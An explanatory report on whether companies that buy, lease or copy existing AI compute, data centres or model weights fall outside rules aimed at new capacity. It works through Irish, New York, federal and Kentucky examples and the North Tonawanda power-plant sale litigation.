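# Does Buying Existing AI Compute or Model Weights Avoid the Rules for New Capacity?

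## What counts as new capacity, and what counts as a transfer

Many government rules on the capacity to build and run artificial intelligence (AI) require official review when someone builds or expands a data centre, exports chips, or trains or first releases a model. These are new-capacity rules. A company can also obtain capacity by buying, leasing or copying what already exists. Whether it then escapes review depends on the wording of each rule and on the kind of asset the company acquires.

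Equinix, which rents out space for other firms' servers, planned to add capacity in Dublin by building a 9.9-megawatt (MW) data centre in the suburb of Clondalkin. From late 2021 the Irish grid operator, EirGrid, had been telling data centre companies it would not connect new facilities in the Dublin area until at least 2028, according to RTÉ's *Data centre operators getting to grips with EirGrid's Dublin connection moratorium*. Equinix applied for a connection and failed to get one, ThinkBusiness reported in *Warning moratorium on data centres could stall growth*. It then proposed to run the site on its own gas generator. In early 2025 the national planning appeals board refused permission against its own inspector's advice, saying that approval would be "inconsistent with national climate ambitions", the Irish Examiner reported in *Planning permission for Dublin data centre denied following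 appeal*.

By then Equinix had agreed to buy two operating Dublin data centres from the telecoms group BT for €59 million. One, at Citywest, has a capacity of 10 MW according to Data Center Dynamics' *Equinix to acquire BT Group's Irish data center business*, almost exactly the size of the one Equinix could not build. Ireland's merger authority, the Competition and Consumer Protection Commission (CCPC), reviewed the purchase for more than seven months, including a full second-phase investigation, before clearing it in August 2025 (CCPC, 2025). The CCPC assessed whether the deal would substantially lessen competition. Its review did not cover grid supply or climate policy, the two grounds on which the Clondalkin plan had failed. Ireland has since replaced the connection ban with a requirement that data centres seeking a connection install generation or batteries able to meet their full demand,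 according to Energy Connects' *Ireland Ends Moratorium on New Power Links to Data Centers*.

The two BT sites house the servers of ordinary businesses. AI companies also buy running data centres, on a much larger scale. *Data Centers Sparked More Investment Than Ever in 2025* (Pascus, 2026) describes how a group that included Microsoft, the chip designer Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI company xAI bought Aligned Data Centers, an operator with more than 50 assets, for $40 billion.

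### Compute, clusters and model weights

Compute means the chips that train and run AI models, and the computing power those chips supply. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives the practical reasons regulators like it as a point of control: advanced training needs many chips, large numbers of chips are hard to hide and easy to count, and few companies make them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds that compute is excludable, meaning whoever has the chips can keep others from using them.

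A cluster is a large number of these chips, networked so that they can work on one job. One of the better documented is Colossus 1, in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, an entry in the research group's data centre directory, puts its computing power at 276,000 H100-equivalents (the H100 is an Nvidia chip used as a common yardstick), its power draw at 340 MW and its capital cost at $12.9 billion. At its theoretical peak of about 5.5 × 10^20 operations a second, the cluster would take a little over two days to perform 10^26 operations, the amount of training above which California's and New York's laws class a model as a frontier model. A real training run would take longer because none sustains the peak rate. Still, someone who buys or rents one existing cluster can train a new model in the most regulated class.

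Training produces model weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds to an input. After training, the weights are stored as a file, and anyone with that file and enough compute can run the model or change it through further training, known as fine-tuning.

"New capacity" can mean capacity that is new to the world or only new to its user. When the AI developer Anthropic leased Colossus 1 in May 2026, its announcement, *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*, referred to "more than 300 megawatts of new capacity". The chips were new to Anthropic, but according to Epoch AI's timeline, the first of them were running in August 2024 and the full 276,000 H100-equivalents were in place by July 2025. A new-capacity rule concerns additions to the world's stock, and the lease added nothing to that stock.

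There is a reasonable case for regulating only new capacity. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) makes it for chips with built-in attestation, a hardware feature that lets a chip prove facts about itself to an outside party. The paper concedes that older chips without the feature will stay in service for a substantial period, but argues that rules need only govern "the margin of new compute", because the ungoverned share shrinks as new chips spread through the installed base. This reasoning is sound for the overall share, but less reassuring about a single buyer who gathers enough older chips in one place during the transition.

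### The forms a transfer can take

A transfer is any change in who owns, controls or can use existing compute or weights. The most familiar form is an asset sale, in which the facility, chips or weights pass to a new legal owner. For example, a 16-year-old data centre in Alpharetta, Georgia, once occupied by BlackBerry, sold for about $63 million in 2022 and for $253 million in August 2025, according to AJC's *What data center companies are spending for Georgia land might shock you* (2026).

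In a share sale, the buyer acquires the company that owns the asset, so the asset's legal owner stays the same while control of that company changes. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI this way in February 2026 (Gerut, 2026, *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*). Each xAI share became 0.1433 of a SpaceX share (SlashGear, *SpaceX Acquires xAI*), and xAI's computing assets came with the company.

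One deal can change both the legal owner of a data centre and who controls it. BT's two Dublin data centres originally belonged to a larger BT company, and the CCPC's *Determination of Merger Notification M/25/018* (2025) records the plan to move them into a separate one, BT Datacentres Ireland Limited, by a business transfer agreement. Equinix's *Welcome to the Customer Resource Centre* (2026) confirms that Equinix then bought that company. BT still controlled the sites after the first step, although their legal owner had changed. Control passed to Equinix when it bought the new company, which remained the legal owner. A rule that applied only to changes of legal owner would therefore cover BT's internal transfer but not the sale to Equinix.

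Chips can also move to another site without changing owners. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls them "easily portable", and the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) relies on this. Under the treaty, owners would keep their chips but would have to relocate them from any facility that inspectors could not adequately secure or monitor. The owner keeps title in such a move, but physical control may pass to whoever runs the new building.

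Leasing and remote access change only who uses the chips. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI, the merged company's AI arm, as the owner of the chips in Colossus 1 and Anthropic as the user. The rent is $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, according to CIO&Leader's *Anthropic leases Musk’s Colossus Data Center for over US $40 Billion*, which cites SpaceX's share prospectus. Control is divided. Musk wrote that SpaceXAI had already moved its own training to a second cluster, and that it reserved the right to reclaim the compute if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. The programmer Willison (2026) observed in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* that Musk would presumably be the judge of that. A customer who rents a few chips by the hour over the internet has the same kind of access on a smaller scale.

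Weights can also pass to new holders through a sale, a license, copying or an open release. A laboratory that is closing down might sell its model to a rival, or a developer might keep ownership and license a cloud company to run the model on the cloud company's machines. Copying needs no contract. An engineer or a thief can put the file on a second server while the first holder keeps its copy. In an open release, the developer posts the weights for anyone to download, so any number of people can hold them without the developer having a list of who they are.

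### Four questions for any rule

Whether a given rule applies to a given transfer comes down to four questions.

1. What event triggers it? Data centre restrictions differ a good deal here. AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums* distinguishes local ordinances that ban the construction of new data centres from ordinances that prohibit the expansion of existing ones. A company that buys a running site and adds a server hall would run into an expansion ban, whereas the purchase alone would trigger neither. Other triggers include a permit application (the event on which New York's 2026 moratorium depends), an export, and the start of a training run.

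2. What object does it cover? It may be a building, a chip, a cluster, a company or a model, and the definition may reach things made out of the original object. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered large models and also any model that someone made by fine-tuning a covered one with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* traces how that definition changed between drafts. Under it, a buyer who ran purchased weights unaltered would have created no new covered model, and a buyer who retrained them heavily would have.

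3. Whom does it bind? The duty may fall on the builder, the exporter, the owner, the operator or the user. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in 2023 and which is no longer in force, placed its reporting duties for powerful models on companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" them. Those words do not obviously describe a company that acquires a finished model and simply runs it.

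4. Does it apply again when the owner or the use changes? Both can change at once. The data centre developer AiOnX paid $500 million for a major stake in Genesis Digital Assets, a Bitcoin miner, and plans to convert the miner's sites to AI, as Amir (2026) reported in *A top data center provider is spending $500 million...*. A permit that regulates a building's power supply might carry over untouched. A permit tied to the purpose of the building might not.

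An affirmative answer to the fourth question may have little practical effect, because a legal duty that revives on every change of user can't be enforced if the authorities never learn of the change. Export controls on chips depend on the end user and the end use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that these controls presuppose an ability to verify both after the sale but do not provide it.

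### Two senses of "evade"

People who complain that a purchase evades a rule may mean that it falls outside the rule's text, or that it causes the harm the rule exists to prevent. A purchase can do one without the other because a rule's trigger is usually a stand-in for something harder to measure. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* argues that training thresholds use compute as a proxy for what a model can do, which is itself a proxy for risk, and that definitions that stack proxies tend to drift from their purpose. Construction is also a proxy, for things such as demand on the grid.

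Equinix's purchase of two operating BT data centres in Dublin fell outside the wording of EirGrid's connection policy but did not undermine its purpose. The policy restricted new facilities because they would add load to a strained grid, and a change of owner adds no load by itself.

The harm is easier to find in Singapore. The government imposed a moratorium on data centre development in 2019 to manage the industry's growth in line with its climate goals, and lifted it in 2022 (Linklaters, *Singapore announces at least 300 megawatts increase in data centre capacity*). In 2020 the operator BDx took over an existing data centre and its lease from the telecoms company Telstra. The next year it began an upgrade that raised capacity from 3.6 MW to 14 MW, according to He (2024), in *BDx Acquires Singapore Data Centre From Hwa Hong for $104M*, though BDx's website gave only 9.6 MW. Either way,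 an existing building gained several megawatts from a project that began during the moratorium. The upgrade also improved energy efficiency by 20 percent, and He (2024) does not report what official approvals it needed, so the government may have been content to allow this growth. The takeover did not harm the policy's aim, but the expansion that followed put pressure on it, and a rule about new sites would not necessarily apply to either.

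A rule can also cover a transfer and still fail to prevent the harm it was meant to stop. Suppose a rule covers every resale of advanced chips, and a buyer applies for a licence, names an acceptable use and receives approval. Two years later, the buyer puts the chips to the very use the licensing authority feared.

Neither sense depends on the buyer's intent. BT (2025) attributed its sale to an "asset-light strategy internationally", and Equinix (2025) spoke of added capacity and new customers. The companies announced the deal in December 2024, after the grid refusal but before the planning board's decision. That timing is equally consistent with a workaround and an ordinary expansion. Companies often buy and sell data centres for commercial reasons. In a survey of nearly 500 executives described in Legal 500's *Data Center M&A* (2026), 73% named telecoms companies raising money from their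 data centres as a driver of deals, and 71% named consolidation among operators. Vincent (2026) reported in *CBRE* that vacancy in the primary markets had fallen to 1.4% by the first half of 2026, a shortage that alone gives companies reason to buy data centres.

Rules do affect the price, however. AJC found Georgia developers making their most striking offers for sites that avoid rezoning fights. In Lexington, Kentucky, the operator DartPoints paid $29 million for an existing campus, with plans for 20 to 30 MW at first and perhaps 70 MW later, around the time the county council voted to pause data centre approvals and zone changes. Smiley Pete's *DartPoints acquires Lexington data center campus* reports that the campus took about six and a half months to sell, so the seller, at least, was probably not reacting to the vote. But a buyer who pays extra for a site with its permits in place is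 responding to the permit system. Officials may even have wanted this, if they aimed to push demand towards land that already has data centres.

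## Construction moratoriums and the sale of existing data centres

New York became the first US state to pause permits for large data centres when Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order 62 on 14 July 2026. The order tells the Department of Environmental Conservation (DEC) to hold applications for discretionary permits, which DEC can refuse on its own judgement, to build or expand data centres that consume, or could consume, 50 MW or more. According to Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026), DEC can still process routine registrations, local governments can still issue their own permits, and any application that DEC had found complete before 14 July goes ahead. Thompson Hine's *New York Hits Pause on Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) notes that the order does not affect permits the state had already issued.

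The pause lasts until the Department of Public Service, which oversees the state's utilities, finishes a study of data centres' environmental effects. Lawyers disagree about whether the study has a deadline. Kosek and Lee's *New York Imposes One-Year Moratorium On Data Center Construction* (2026) says the department has 12 months, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026) finds no deadline in the order.

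Six weeks earlier, state legislators had passed a broader measure, the *Responsible Data Center Development Act* (2026). It would bar DEC for one year from issuing any approval to a data centre with a peak demand of 20 MW or more. It exempts modifications and renewals of earlier approvals, as well as data centres whose construction begins by the day the Act takes effect. Hochul had neither signed nor vetoed it by 23 November 2026 and has until the end of the year to decide, according to WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026). Two days later, WAMC's *WNYC's Jon Campbell discusses how Gov. Hochul has positioned herself* (2026) still described the decision as pending. If she receives the Act after the legislature has adjourned and leaves it unsigned for 30 days, it does not become law, as Mintz's *New York Legislature Passes First-In-The-Nation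 Data Center Moratorium, Awaiting Governor's Signature* (2026) explains.

The federal bill, S. 4214, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), is the strictest of the three texts. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced it in March 2026, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez backs the proposal in the House. It would halt the "construction or upgrading of new or existing" AI data centres, with no exemption for permits already issued or work already under way. The halt would last until Congress passed laws on the safety of AI products, on jobs and on the local effects of data centres, and expressly ended it. The bill went to the Senate's commerce committee and is not law.

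A sale does not trigger any of these texts, but what the buyer does next may. The table compares four purchases, assuming in the first three rows that the site is large enough for each text to apply.

| What the company buys | Executive Order 62 | New York Act | S. 4214 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A running site, left as it is | No pause | No pause | No halt |
| A running site, refitted with denser AI chips | Pause if the work is an expansion and needs a new discretionary state permit | Probably exempt | Halt if the refit is an "upgrading" |
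| A site with permits but no buildings | Construction can go ahead on issued permits | Construction can go ahead on issued permits | Halt |
| Two adjoining sites, brought under one owner | No change, since ownership is not part of the test | Combined site may pass 20 MW | Combined site may pass 20 MW |

### Running sites and refits

A construction moratorium does not stop a company from buying a running data centre and leaving it unchanged, but the buyer may still take on other duties. The New York Act combines its one-year pause with standing rules that cover existing sites. Every data centre with a peak load of 5 MW or more would have to get a third of its electricity from renewable sources from 2030 and 90% from 2040. Utilities would also have to put data centres of 20 MW or more in a separate customer class that pays the full cost of serving it. These duties depend on a data centre's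 size, not its age or owner, so buying an old site would not avoid them.

Refits are harder to classify. A buyer who replaces old servers with AI chips within the building's existing power supply may need no discretionary state permit, so DEC would have no application to hold under Executive Order 62. Adding gas turbines or enlarging the water intake could require such a permit.

Greenidge Generation runs a bitcoin mine with more than 20,000 computers at a 107 MW fossil-fuelled plant in the Finger Lakes region. In July 2026 it renamed itself Vulcan Infrastructure and Power, announced plans to develop the site as a data centre and asked for another 200 MW from the grid (WXXI News, *Upstate NY crypto mine seeks to become data center*, 2026). DEC would not say whether the order applied, only that it had received no new application for the change of use.

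A buyer of the Greenidge plant, which has not been sold, would face the same uncertainty. If a bitcoin mine already counts as a data centre, replacing its mining machines with AI chips only changes the use of an existing facility, and the expansion is the extra 200 MW. But under the order's definition, as quoted by Mondaq (2026), a data centre must provide data storage, cloud computing or content delivery. A mine arguably provides none of these, so converting it could itself count as building a new data centre. Lisa Perfetto, an attorney at the environmental group Earthjustice, sees little difference between the bitcoin mining and data centre businesses and wants the state to settle the matter quickly.

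The New York Act has the lower threshold, but it may be more lenient towards the expansion of existing sites. It exempts large data centres "commencing construction on or before" the effective date. Read literally, this exempts the whole data centre from the pause, including any extension planned later, though a court might treat each extension as separate construction. The exemption for modified permits is also unclear. Section 70-0115 of the *New York Environmental Conservation Law* lets DEC treat a request for a material change as an application for a new permit, and the Act does not specify whether such a request would still count as a modification.

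Whether buying an existing data centre avoids S. 4214 depends on how the bill defines an AI data centre. A site counts if its operator develops or runs AI models there "at scale", however little power it draws. It also counts if it exceeds 20 MW and either can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or has liquid cooling that reaches individual components. An eight-chip server built on Nvidia's H100 draws about 10 kilowatts, so two of them in a rack are enough to reach the 20-kilowatt threshold.

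Suppose a company buys a 30 MW data centre that hosts ordinary business software on 8-kilowatt racks, and installs 40-kilowatt racks for AI. The company could argue that it is not upgrading an AI data centre, because the site was not one before the work started. But the work creates an AI data centre, which looks much like constructing a new one in an old building. The bill defines neither "construction" nor "upgrading", so it is also unclear whether routine maintenance, such as replacing failed chips with a newer model, counts as upgrading. A wholesale switch to faster chips would be an upgrade in the ordinary sense of the word.

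### Permitted land without buildings

Under Executive Order 62, whether a planned data centre can go ahead depends on the status of its permits. A developer with every state permit for a 100 MW data centre can build it, and so can a company that buys the land and properly takes over the permits. If a discretionary permit is missing and DEC had not found the application complete by 14 July, the buyer has to wait, as the seller would have.

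Completed applications may therefore be valuable in themselves. New York's permit rules allow an applicant to transfer a pending application to someone else. A buyer could take over one that DEC had found complete before the cut-off and keep its exemption from the pause, provided DEC approved the transfer. No other applications can now qualify for this exemption.

The Act would work much the same way from its own effective date. DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) describes the Act's exemption for construction already begun, which an unbuilt site could not use. But the Act restricts only what DEC may issue, so an owner could still use a permit it already held. S. 4214 would stop construction even at sites with permits, which would remove most of the reason to pay extra for such a site. Owners who had spent heavily in reliance on their permits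 might challenge such a halt in court. Davis Wright Tremaine lists whether developers have acquired such "vested rights" among the unsettled questions even about New York's milder order.

### Combining and dividing sites

Executive Order 62 defines a data centre as a facility or group of facilities "located on the same site or contiguous sites". The definition that Mondaq quotes has no ownership test. Two adjoining 30 MW facilities therefore count as 60 MW even if they belong to rivals, and putting them under one owner or selling one of them does not change the total counted towards the threshold. Taken literally, the definition could put a small operator's expansion on hold because of its neighbour's power demand.

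The other two texts make ownership part of the definition. S. 4214 adds together everything on connected sites that is owned or operated by the same company or by companies under common control. The New York Act combines facilities "under common ownership or control at the same site", and includes control by contract as well as by shareholding. It does not define "site", so it is unclear whether two adjoining plots would count as the same one.

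Two unrelated companies might own adjoining 12 MW data centres with dense racks, which they use for scientific simulation rather than AI. Neither building is an AI data centre under S. 4214, because neither exceeds 20 MW. If one company buys the other's building, the two become a single 24 MW site that also meets the equipment test, so it counts as an AI data centre. The purchase is allowed, and the buyer can run both buildings indefinitely, but it can no longer upgrade either one.

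A sale can also take a site out of the equipment test. The owner of a 30 MW site could sell half to an unrelated company, and each owner could then install dense racks without meeting the test, as long as its half did not exceed 20 MW. The bill treats facilities that one company owns or operates as a single facility, so the split would fail if the seller kept operating both halves. The split also would not help a company that openly trains or runs AI models at scale, since the use test has no minimum size. The loophole is therefore narrow, and it helps only an owner who wants to build or upgrade.

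Outside construction, the main effect of crossing the threshold in S. 4214 is public reporting. The Secretary of Energy would have to publish quarterly reports on every AI data centre's energy and water use, the financial vehicles behind its operation and its agreements on land. The New York Act goes further, since a purchase that took a combined site past 20 MW would move the site into the separate class of utility customer even if the owner built nothing.

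Whether the Act applies can also depend on the buyer, because it does not cover research facilities that a public research institution owns or controls. A large computing centre that such an institution sold to a company would come under the Act, and one it bought from a company could become exempt.

S. 4214 is much stricter about transfers abroad than about domestic sales. It would require the Secretary of Commerce to prohibit the export, re-export or in-country transfer of computing hardware for AI data centres or other large-scale AI work if the country lacks laws comparable to those the bill demands of Congress. In US export law, "in-country transfer" means a change of end use or end user within one foreign country. A company in such a country therefore could not sell its chips to a neighbouring AI data centre, although an American company could sell a whole running data centre to a rival.

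### What passes to the buyer

The value of an existing site depends on how much of its legal position the buyer can keep. New York's general rule on permit transfers, *Applications for permit renewals, reissuances and modifications, including transferring or relinquishing permits*, in the New York Codes, Rules and Regulations, requires an application to the Department of Environmental Conservation (DEC), normally filed at least 30 days before the transfer. The new holder must propose no significant change in the project's design or operation and must meet the permit's financial and insurance obligations. DEC may examine the buyer's compliance record, and the seller must resolve any violations before the transfer. DEC can refuse the transfer, but it normally must decide within 15 days.

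The details vary by permit:

- **Air.** Under New York Codes, Rules and Regulations' *Change in ownership*, an owner can transfer an air permit if the way the facility operates and its emissions stay the same. Smaller sources that only have to register need to notify DEC within 30 days of the transfer, according to New York Codes, Rules and Regulations' *Notification of changes in ownership*.
- **Water discharge.** The buyer or seller must apply at least 30 days ahead for operation to continue without a break. If the volume or content of the discharge will go beyond what the permit allows, New York Codes, Rules and Regulations' *Transfer of permit* requires a new application.
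- **Water withdrawal.** Nobody can transfer these permits. The buyer has to apply for a new one.

These rules favour a buyer who leaves the site unchanged. A refit that adds generators or changes the cooling system can require a new permit application, which a moratorium on permits would cover. DEC's regulations list a change of ownership among the minor, administrative changes to a permit, so either New York text is unlikely to block an ordinary transfer, though neither explicitly mentions transfers. Kosek and Lee warn that DEC may read the order more broadly than its wording supports, though their warning is about renewals.

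The main risk for a buyer is water withdrawal, at least at sites that draw large volumes from their own source, because the buyer needs a new permit. If the data centre is already running, that permit is not for construction or expansion, so Executive Order 62 should not delay it, and the Act would exempt the site because its construction began long ago. If the site is unbuilt, the buyer's application would arrive after the cut-off, and DEC would probably have to hold it under the order or refuse the permit under the Act, leaving the project without the permit that the seller had.

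A share sale seems to avoid the state's transfer rules, because they concern a change of permit holder and the company named on the permits stays the same. That company would apparently keep even the water withdrawal permit without applying to DEC.

Land-use approvals transfer even more easily. Zoning in New York generally governs how land is used, regardless of who owns it, so an approval and its conditions ordinarily stay with the land when it is sold. A buyer who plans a different use may need a new approval. Whether the buyer can take over the grid connection depends on the seller's contract with the utility. If the site includes a power plant, the sale may also need a regulator's consent, as it did when a bitcoin miner bought the plant at North Tonawanda.

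### Why companies buy existing sites

In Hawesville, Kentucky, the closure of an aluminium smelter left about 482 MW of transmission capacity unused. TeraWulf, a bitcoin miner turned data centre developer, is building an AI campus there. Buying the site spared the company a long wait for transmission lines, but it still needed a new supply agreement to draw power through them. TeraWulf (2026) announced that the state's utility regulator had approved the agreement in August 2026 after examining who would bear the costs.

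TeraWulf bought its second Kentucky site, Muskie, in May 2026, before the site's power supply was in place. The local utility is still developing the substation that will serve it. According to TeraWulf (2026), the company has since doubled its contracted supply there from 500 MW to 1 GW, with the second 500 MW due in 2029 if the regulator approves. Buying a site like this secures a place in the queue for new capacity, so it leads to more construction rather than replacing it.

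In July 2025 the AI cloud company CoreWeave agreed to buy Core Scientific, another former bitcoin miner, for about $9 billion in shares. The deal would have given CoreWeave existing sites in several states with about 1.3 gigawatts of power capacity. Core Scientific's shareholders voted it down that October, many because they thought the price was too low. CoreWeave kept using the data centres it already rented from Core Scientific.

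Nscale, a British AI cloud company, did complete its purchase of the Monarch campus in West Virginia. It was attracted by the land and a plan for on-site power, and most of the data centre capacity was still to be built. If S. 4214 became law, Nscale could keep the campus but not build on it, whereas CoreWeave could have kept running Core Scientific's finished halls if it had bought them.

These deals show that AI companies will pay for power they can get sooner, but not that the buyers wanted to escape a moratorium. CoreWeave made its bid a year before Executive Order 62 and eight months before S. 4214, and Core Scientific had no sites in New York. CoreWeave also expected to save more than $10 billion in future rent by becoming its own landlord, which would have been reason enough to bid even in a state with no restrictions. Grid queues give buyers another motive. In May 2026, two months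 before New York imposed any pause, data centres had requested nearly 12 gigawatts in that state's queue alone, according to DLA Piper.

A moratorium can make existing sites more valuable, whatever a company's original reason for buying them. TeraWulf's chief executive, Paul Prager, made this argument about the company's Lake Mariner campus in New York, which is already running and has its expansion permits. According to Barchart's *The $3.5 Billion Reason TeraWulf Stock Is in Focus Today*, he presented the pause as an advantage for companies that had secured their infrastructure. TeraWulf's shares fell sharply on the day of the order, but the company's plan to borrow $3.5 billion came out at the same time, so the fall is weak evidence of how investors valued the permits. Analysts at the brokerage Needham thought Lake Mariner's signed capacity was safe but saw some risk to TeraWulf's planned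 expansion at another New York site, a risk Prager disputed.

### Other states

Before New York acted, Maine's legislature passed an 18-month moratorium on large data centre projects, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April 2026, according to *New York Assembly Approves One Year Pause on Large Data Centers* (Casper, 2026). Mills objected that the bill made no exception for a data centre planned at a closed paper mill in the town of Jay. Like the Kentucky smelter, the mill was an existing industrial site, but the data centre would have been new, so the bill would have covered it.

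By June, legislators had proposed moratoriums in at least a dozen more states. Kentucky's governor, Andy Beshear, has issued Executive Order 2026-494 on data centre development, and TeraWulf says it will develop Muskie in line with the order's requirements. In New York, Hochul plans to seek legislation in the 2027 session on tax incentives for the largest data centres and on who pays for the grid they need. Such rules could apply to existing data centres as well as new ones, which would reduce the advantage of buying an existing site.

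## How sales of power plants and reactors are reviewed

New York's moratorium texts do not cover the sale of a running data centre, but the state has long required official consent when a power plant changes owners. A dispute over a gas plant in North Tonawanda, near Buffalo, tested what that consent involves when the buyer plans to run the plant far more than the seller did.

### The North Tonawanda sale

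Fortistar North Tonawanda owns and operates the plant, which can generate 55 MW. In March 2021 the cryptocurrency miner Digihost announced that it had agreed to buy the plant to power its mining, according to a 2023 decision published by the New York Courts. The deal worked like a share sale, with Digihost buying Fortistar itself from its parent company, North Tonawanda Holdings.

Opponents objected to how the new owner would use the plant. Buffalo Niagara Waterkeeper (2021), a conservation group, told the state's Public Service Commission (PSC) that Digihost would burn fossil fuels solely to run its mine. Earthjustice, which represented the opponents in court, said the plant had been running only 10 to 74 days a year and that the switch to continuous operation raised carbon dioxide emissions by as much as 3,500% (RTO Insider, *Court Nullifies Sale of NY Peaker to Crypto Miner*, 2024).

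That percentage seems to use the year the plant ran least as its baseline. Going from 10 days a year to 365 means running 36.5 times as long, an increase of 3,550%. From a 74-day year, the increase is a little under 400%. On either baseline, the plant could emit far more without adding capacity.

In April 2021 Fortistar and Digihost asked the PSC to declare that the sale needed no further review or, failing that, to approve it as in the public interest. The PSC made the declaration in September 2022. Many commenters had raised the state's climate law, but the PSC considered climate outside its limited review. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) also approved the sale that year, after examining its effects on competition, rates and regulation.

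The Clean Air Coalition of Western New York and the Sierra Club sued in January 2023, and the sale closed the following month. Climate Litigation Database's *Clean Air Coalition of Western New York, Inc* records the later rulings. A trial court dismissed the case as premature because the PSC had not yet decided whether to rehear the matter, but an appeals court revived it in March 2024. That November, Justice Platkin (2024), in *Matter of Clean Air Coalition of W. N.Y., Inc*, annulled the PSC's declaration and its later refusal to rehear the matter. The companies appealed without the PSC and lost on 28 May 2026.

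### Why the declaration counted as an approval

The appeals court began with the consent requirement in New York's Public Service Law. Section 70 forbids an electricity company to transfer its "franchise, works or system" without the PSC's written consent, and section 83 applies the same rule to steam companies. The PSC's precedents required the owners of such companies to seek approval too. Fortistar had not transferred its plant to anyone, but these precedents made it difficult to argue that a sale further up the ownership chain needed no consent.

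Those precedents created what the PSC calls the Wallkill Presumption, named after the Wallkill Generating Company, whose regulation the PSC settled in orders of 1991 and 1994. The PSC reasoned that companies selling power in a competitive wholesale market need less supervision than monopoly utilities. When someone buys a direct or indirect parent of such a generator, the PSC presumes that a full review is unnecessary. The presumption does not hold if the deal could create market power or harm captive ratepayers, who cannot switch to another supplier. The PSC found neither risk in Digihost's purchase.

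The companies argued that the PSC had therefore approved nothing and had only stated that a law did not apply. Platkin rejected this because the 1994 order required owners to petition for approval, and the PSC would consider those petitions with "reduced scrutiny". The sale would have been unlawful without the PSC's consent, so a declaration that let it proceed was a form of consent. In *Matter of Clean Air Coalition of Western New York, Inc* (2026), Justice Powers agreed for a unanimous appeals court that the declaration "had the effect of approval".

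Because the declaration counted as an approval, New York's Climate Leadership and Community Protection Act applied. Section 7(2) of the 2019 law covers permits, licences and "other administrative approvals and decisions" by every state agency. Before issuing one, the agency must consider whether it would interfere with the state's greenhouse gas emissions limits. The agency can still approve a project that would interfere with them, but it must justify the decision in detail and identify alternatives or ways to reduce the harm.

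The PSC's second defence relied on the plant's existing air permit. When it refused to rehear the matter in June 2023, it pointed out that the previous owner could have run the plant harder, up to the permit's limits, without asking the PSC. It concluded in a single sentence that its declaration would not interfere with the state's emissions limits. Powers held that the PSC could not use a permit from DEC, the state's environmental regulator, to settle what effects its own decision would have. The legislature had meant the climate law to give agencies additional authority over emissions, so DEC's regulation of the plant did not excuse the PSC from its duty.

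The PSC's point about the previous owner is still relevant to the facts. The permit may well have allowed the plant to run continuously, but by the opponents' figures the seller had never come close to doing so, presumably because selling power to the grid was profitable only when demand was high. Digihost brought a customer that wanted power day and night. A proper review would have to decide how much of the increase in emissions the sale caused, and the courts left that question to the PSC.

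The opponents also argued that the PSC should have considered the burden on disadvantaged communities near the plant. Platkin ruled that the PSC could not have breached a duty to communities the state had not yet identified. The state finalised its list of those communities in March 2023, six months after the declaration.

### What happened after the rulings

The courts annulled the PSC's decisions but left the sale in place, although the headline on RTO Insider's report suggests otherwise. Earthjustice acknowledged in 2024 that Digihost kept the plant. The companies had argued that the lawsuit was pointless because the deal had closed and undoing the later construction would be expensive. The appeals court answered in its 2024 ruling that a climate review could still lead to measures short of reversing the sale, such as requirements to reduce the plant's environmental harm.

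The PSC did begin a new review. The 2026 judgment cites a staff directive from September 2025, the second in the case, that sought clarification and documents. Earthjustice's *Appeals Court Delivers Blow to North Tonawanda Crypto Operation* states that the judges found the PSC's climate analysis still incomplete, but the judgment contains no such finding. It mentions the new review only as evidence that the PSC's one-sentence conclusion in 2023 was not a full analysis. Neither document reports a final decision, although more than three years had passed since the sale closed.

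The Wallkill Presumption also remains in use. In July 2026 the PSC used it to allow the asset manager Brookfield to take over four New York solar projects by buying their developer, Boralex. This account comes from *Your wish is our command* (houseofgreen, 2026), a blog post by an opponent of the deal whose lawyer had argued that the PSC must document a climate review. A solar farm is an easier case than a gas plant because a new owner is unlikely to raise its emissions.

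The need for consent has not stopped sales of gas plants either. In August 2026 the PSC and FERC approved PowerTransitions' purchase of the 1,242 MW Roseton plant, which is more than twenty times the size of the North Tonawanda plant. It was the company's sixth gas plant purchase in New York that year, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *FERC Greenlights PowerTransitions' 6th NY Gas Plant, Nobody Objected* (2026).

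Digihost, now called Digi Power X, wants to replace its bitcoin machines in North Tonawanda with AI computers. WBEN's *DigiHost presents plans to transition to AI data center in North Tonawanda* (2026) describes a proposed two-storey building of 80,000 square feet. Residents called this an expansion that the city's moratorium should prevent. The company described it as an equipment swap that would replace 20,000 noisy computer fans with 20 cooling fans. Kassahun (2026), in *North Tonawanda approves one-year moratorium extension amid AI facility concerns*, reported that the city council extended the moratorium by a year that month.

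Two other rules affected how the plant could be used, whether or not it was sold. One requires anyone connecting a large electrical load to first submit a proposal to the grid operator, so that engineers can study the effects. Federal investigators concluded that Digihost broke this rule between February and April 2022, a year before it owned the plant, by connecting mining machines that drew up to about 30 MW. The company paid a $45,000 penalty without admitting or denying the violation, according to Mondaq's *FERC Approves Settlement Penalizing Crypto Mining Company For Violating NYISO Interconnection Rules* (2026).

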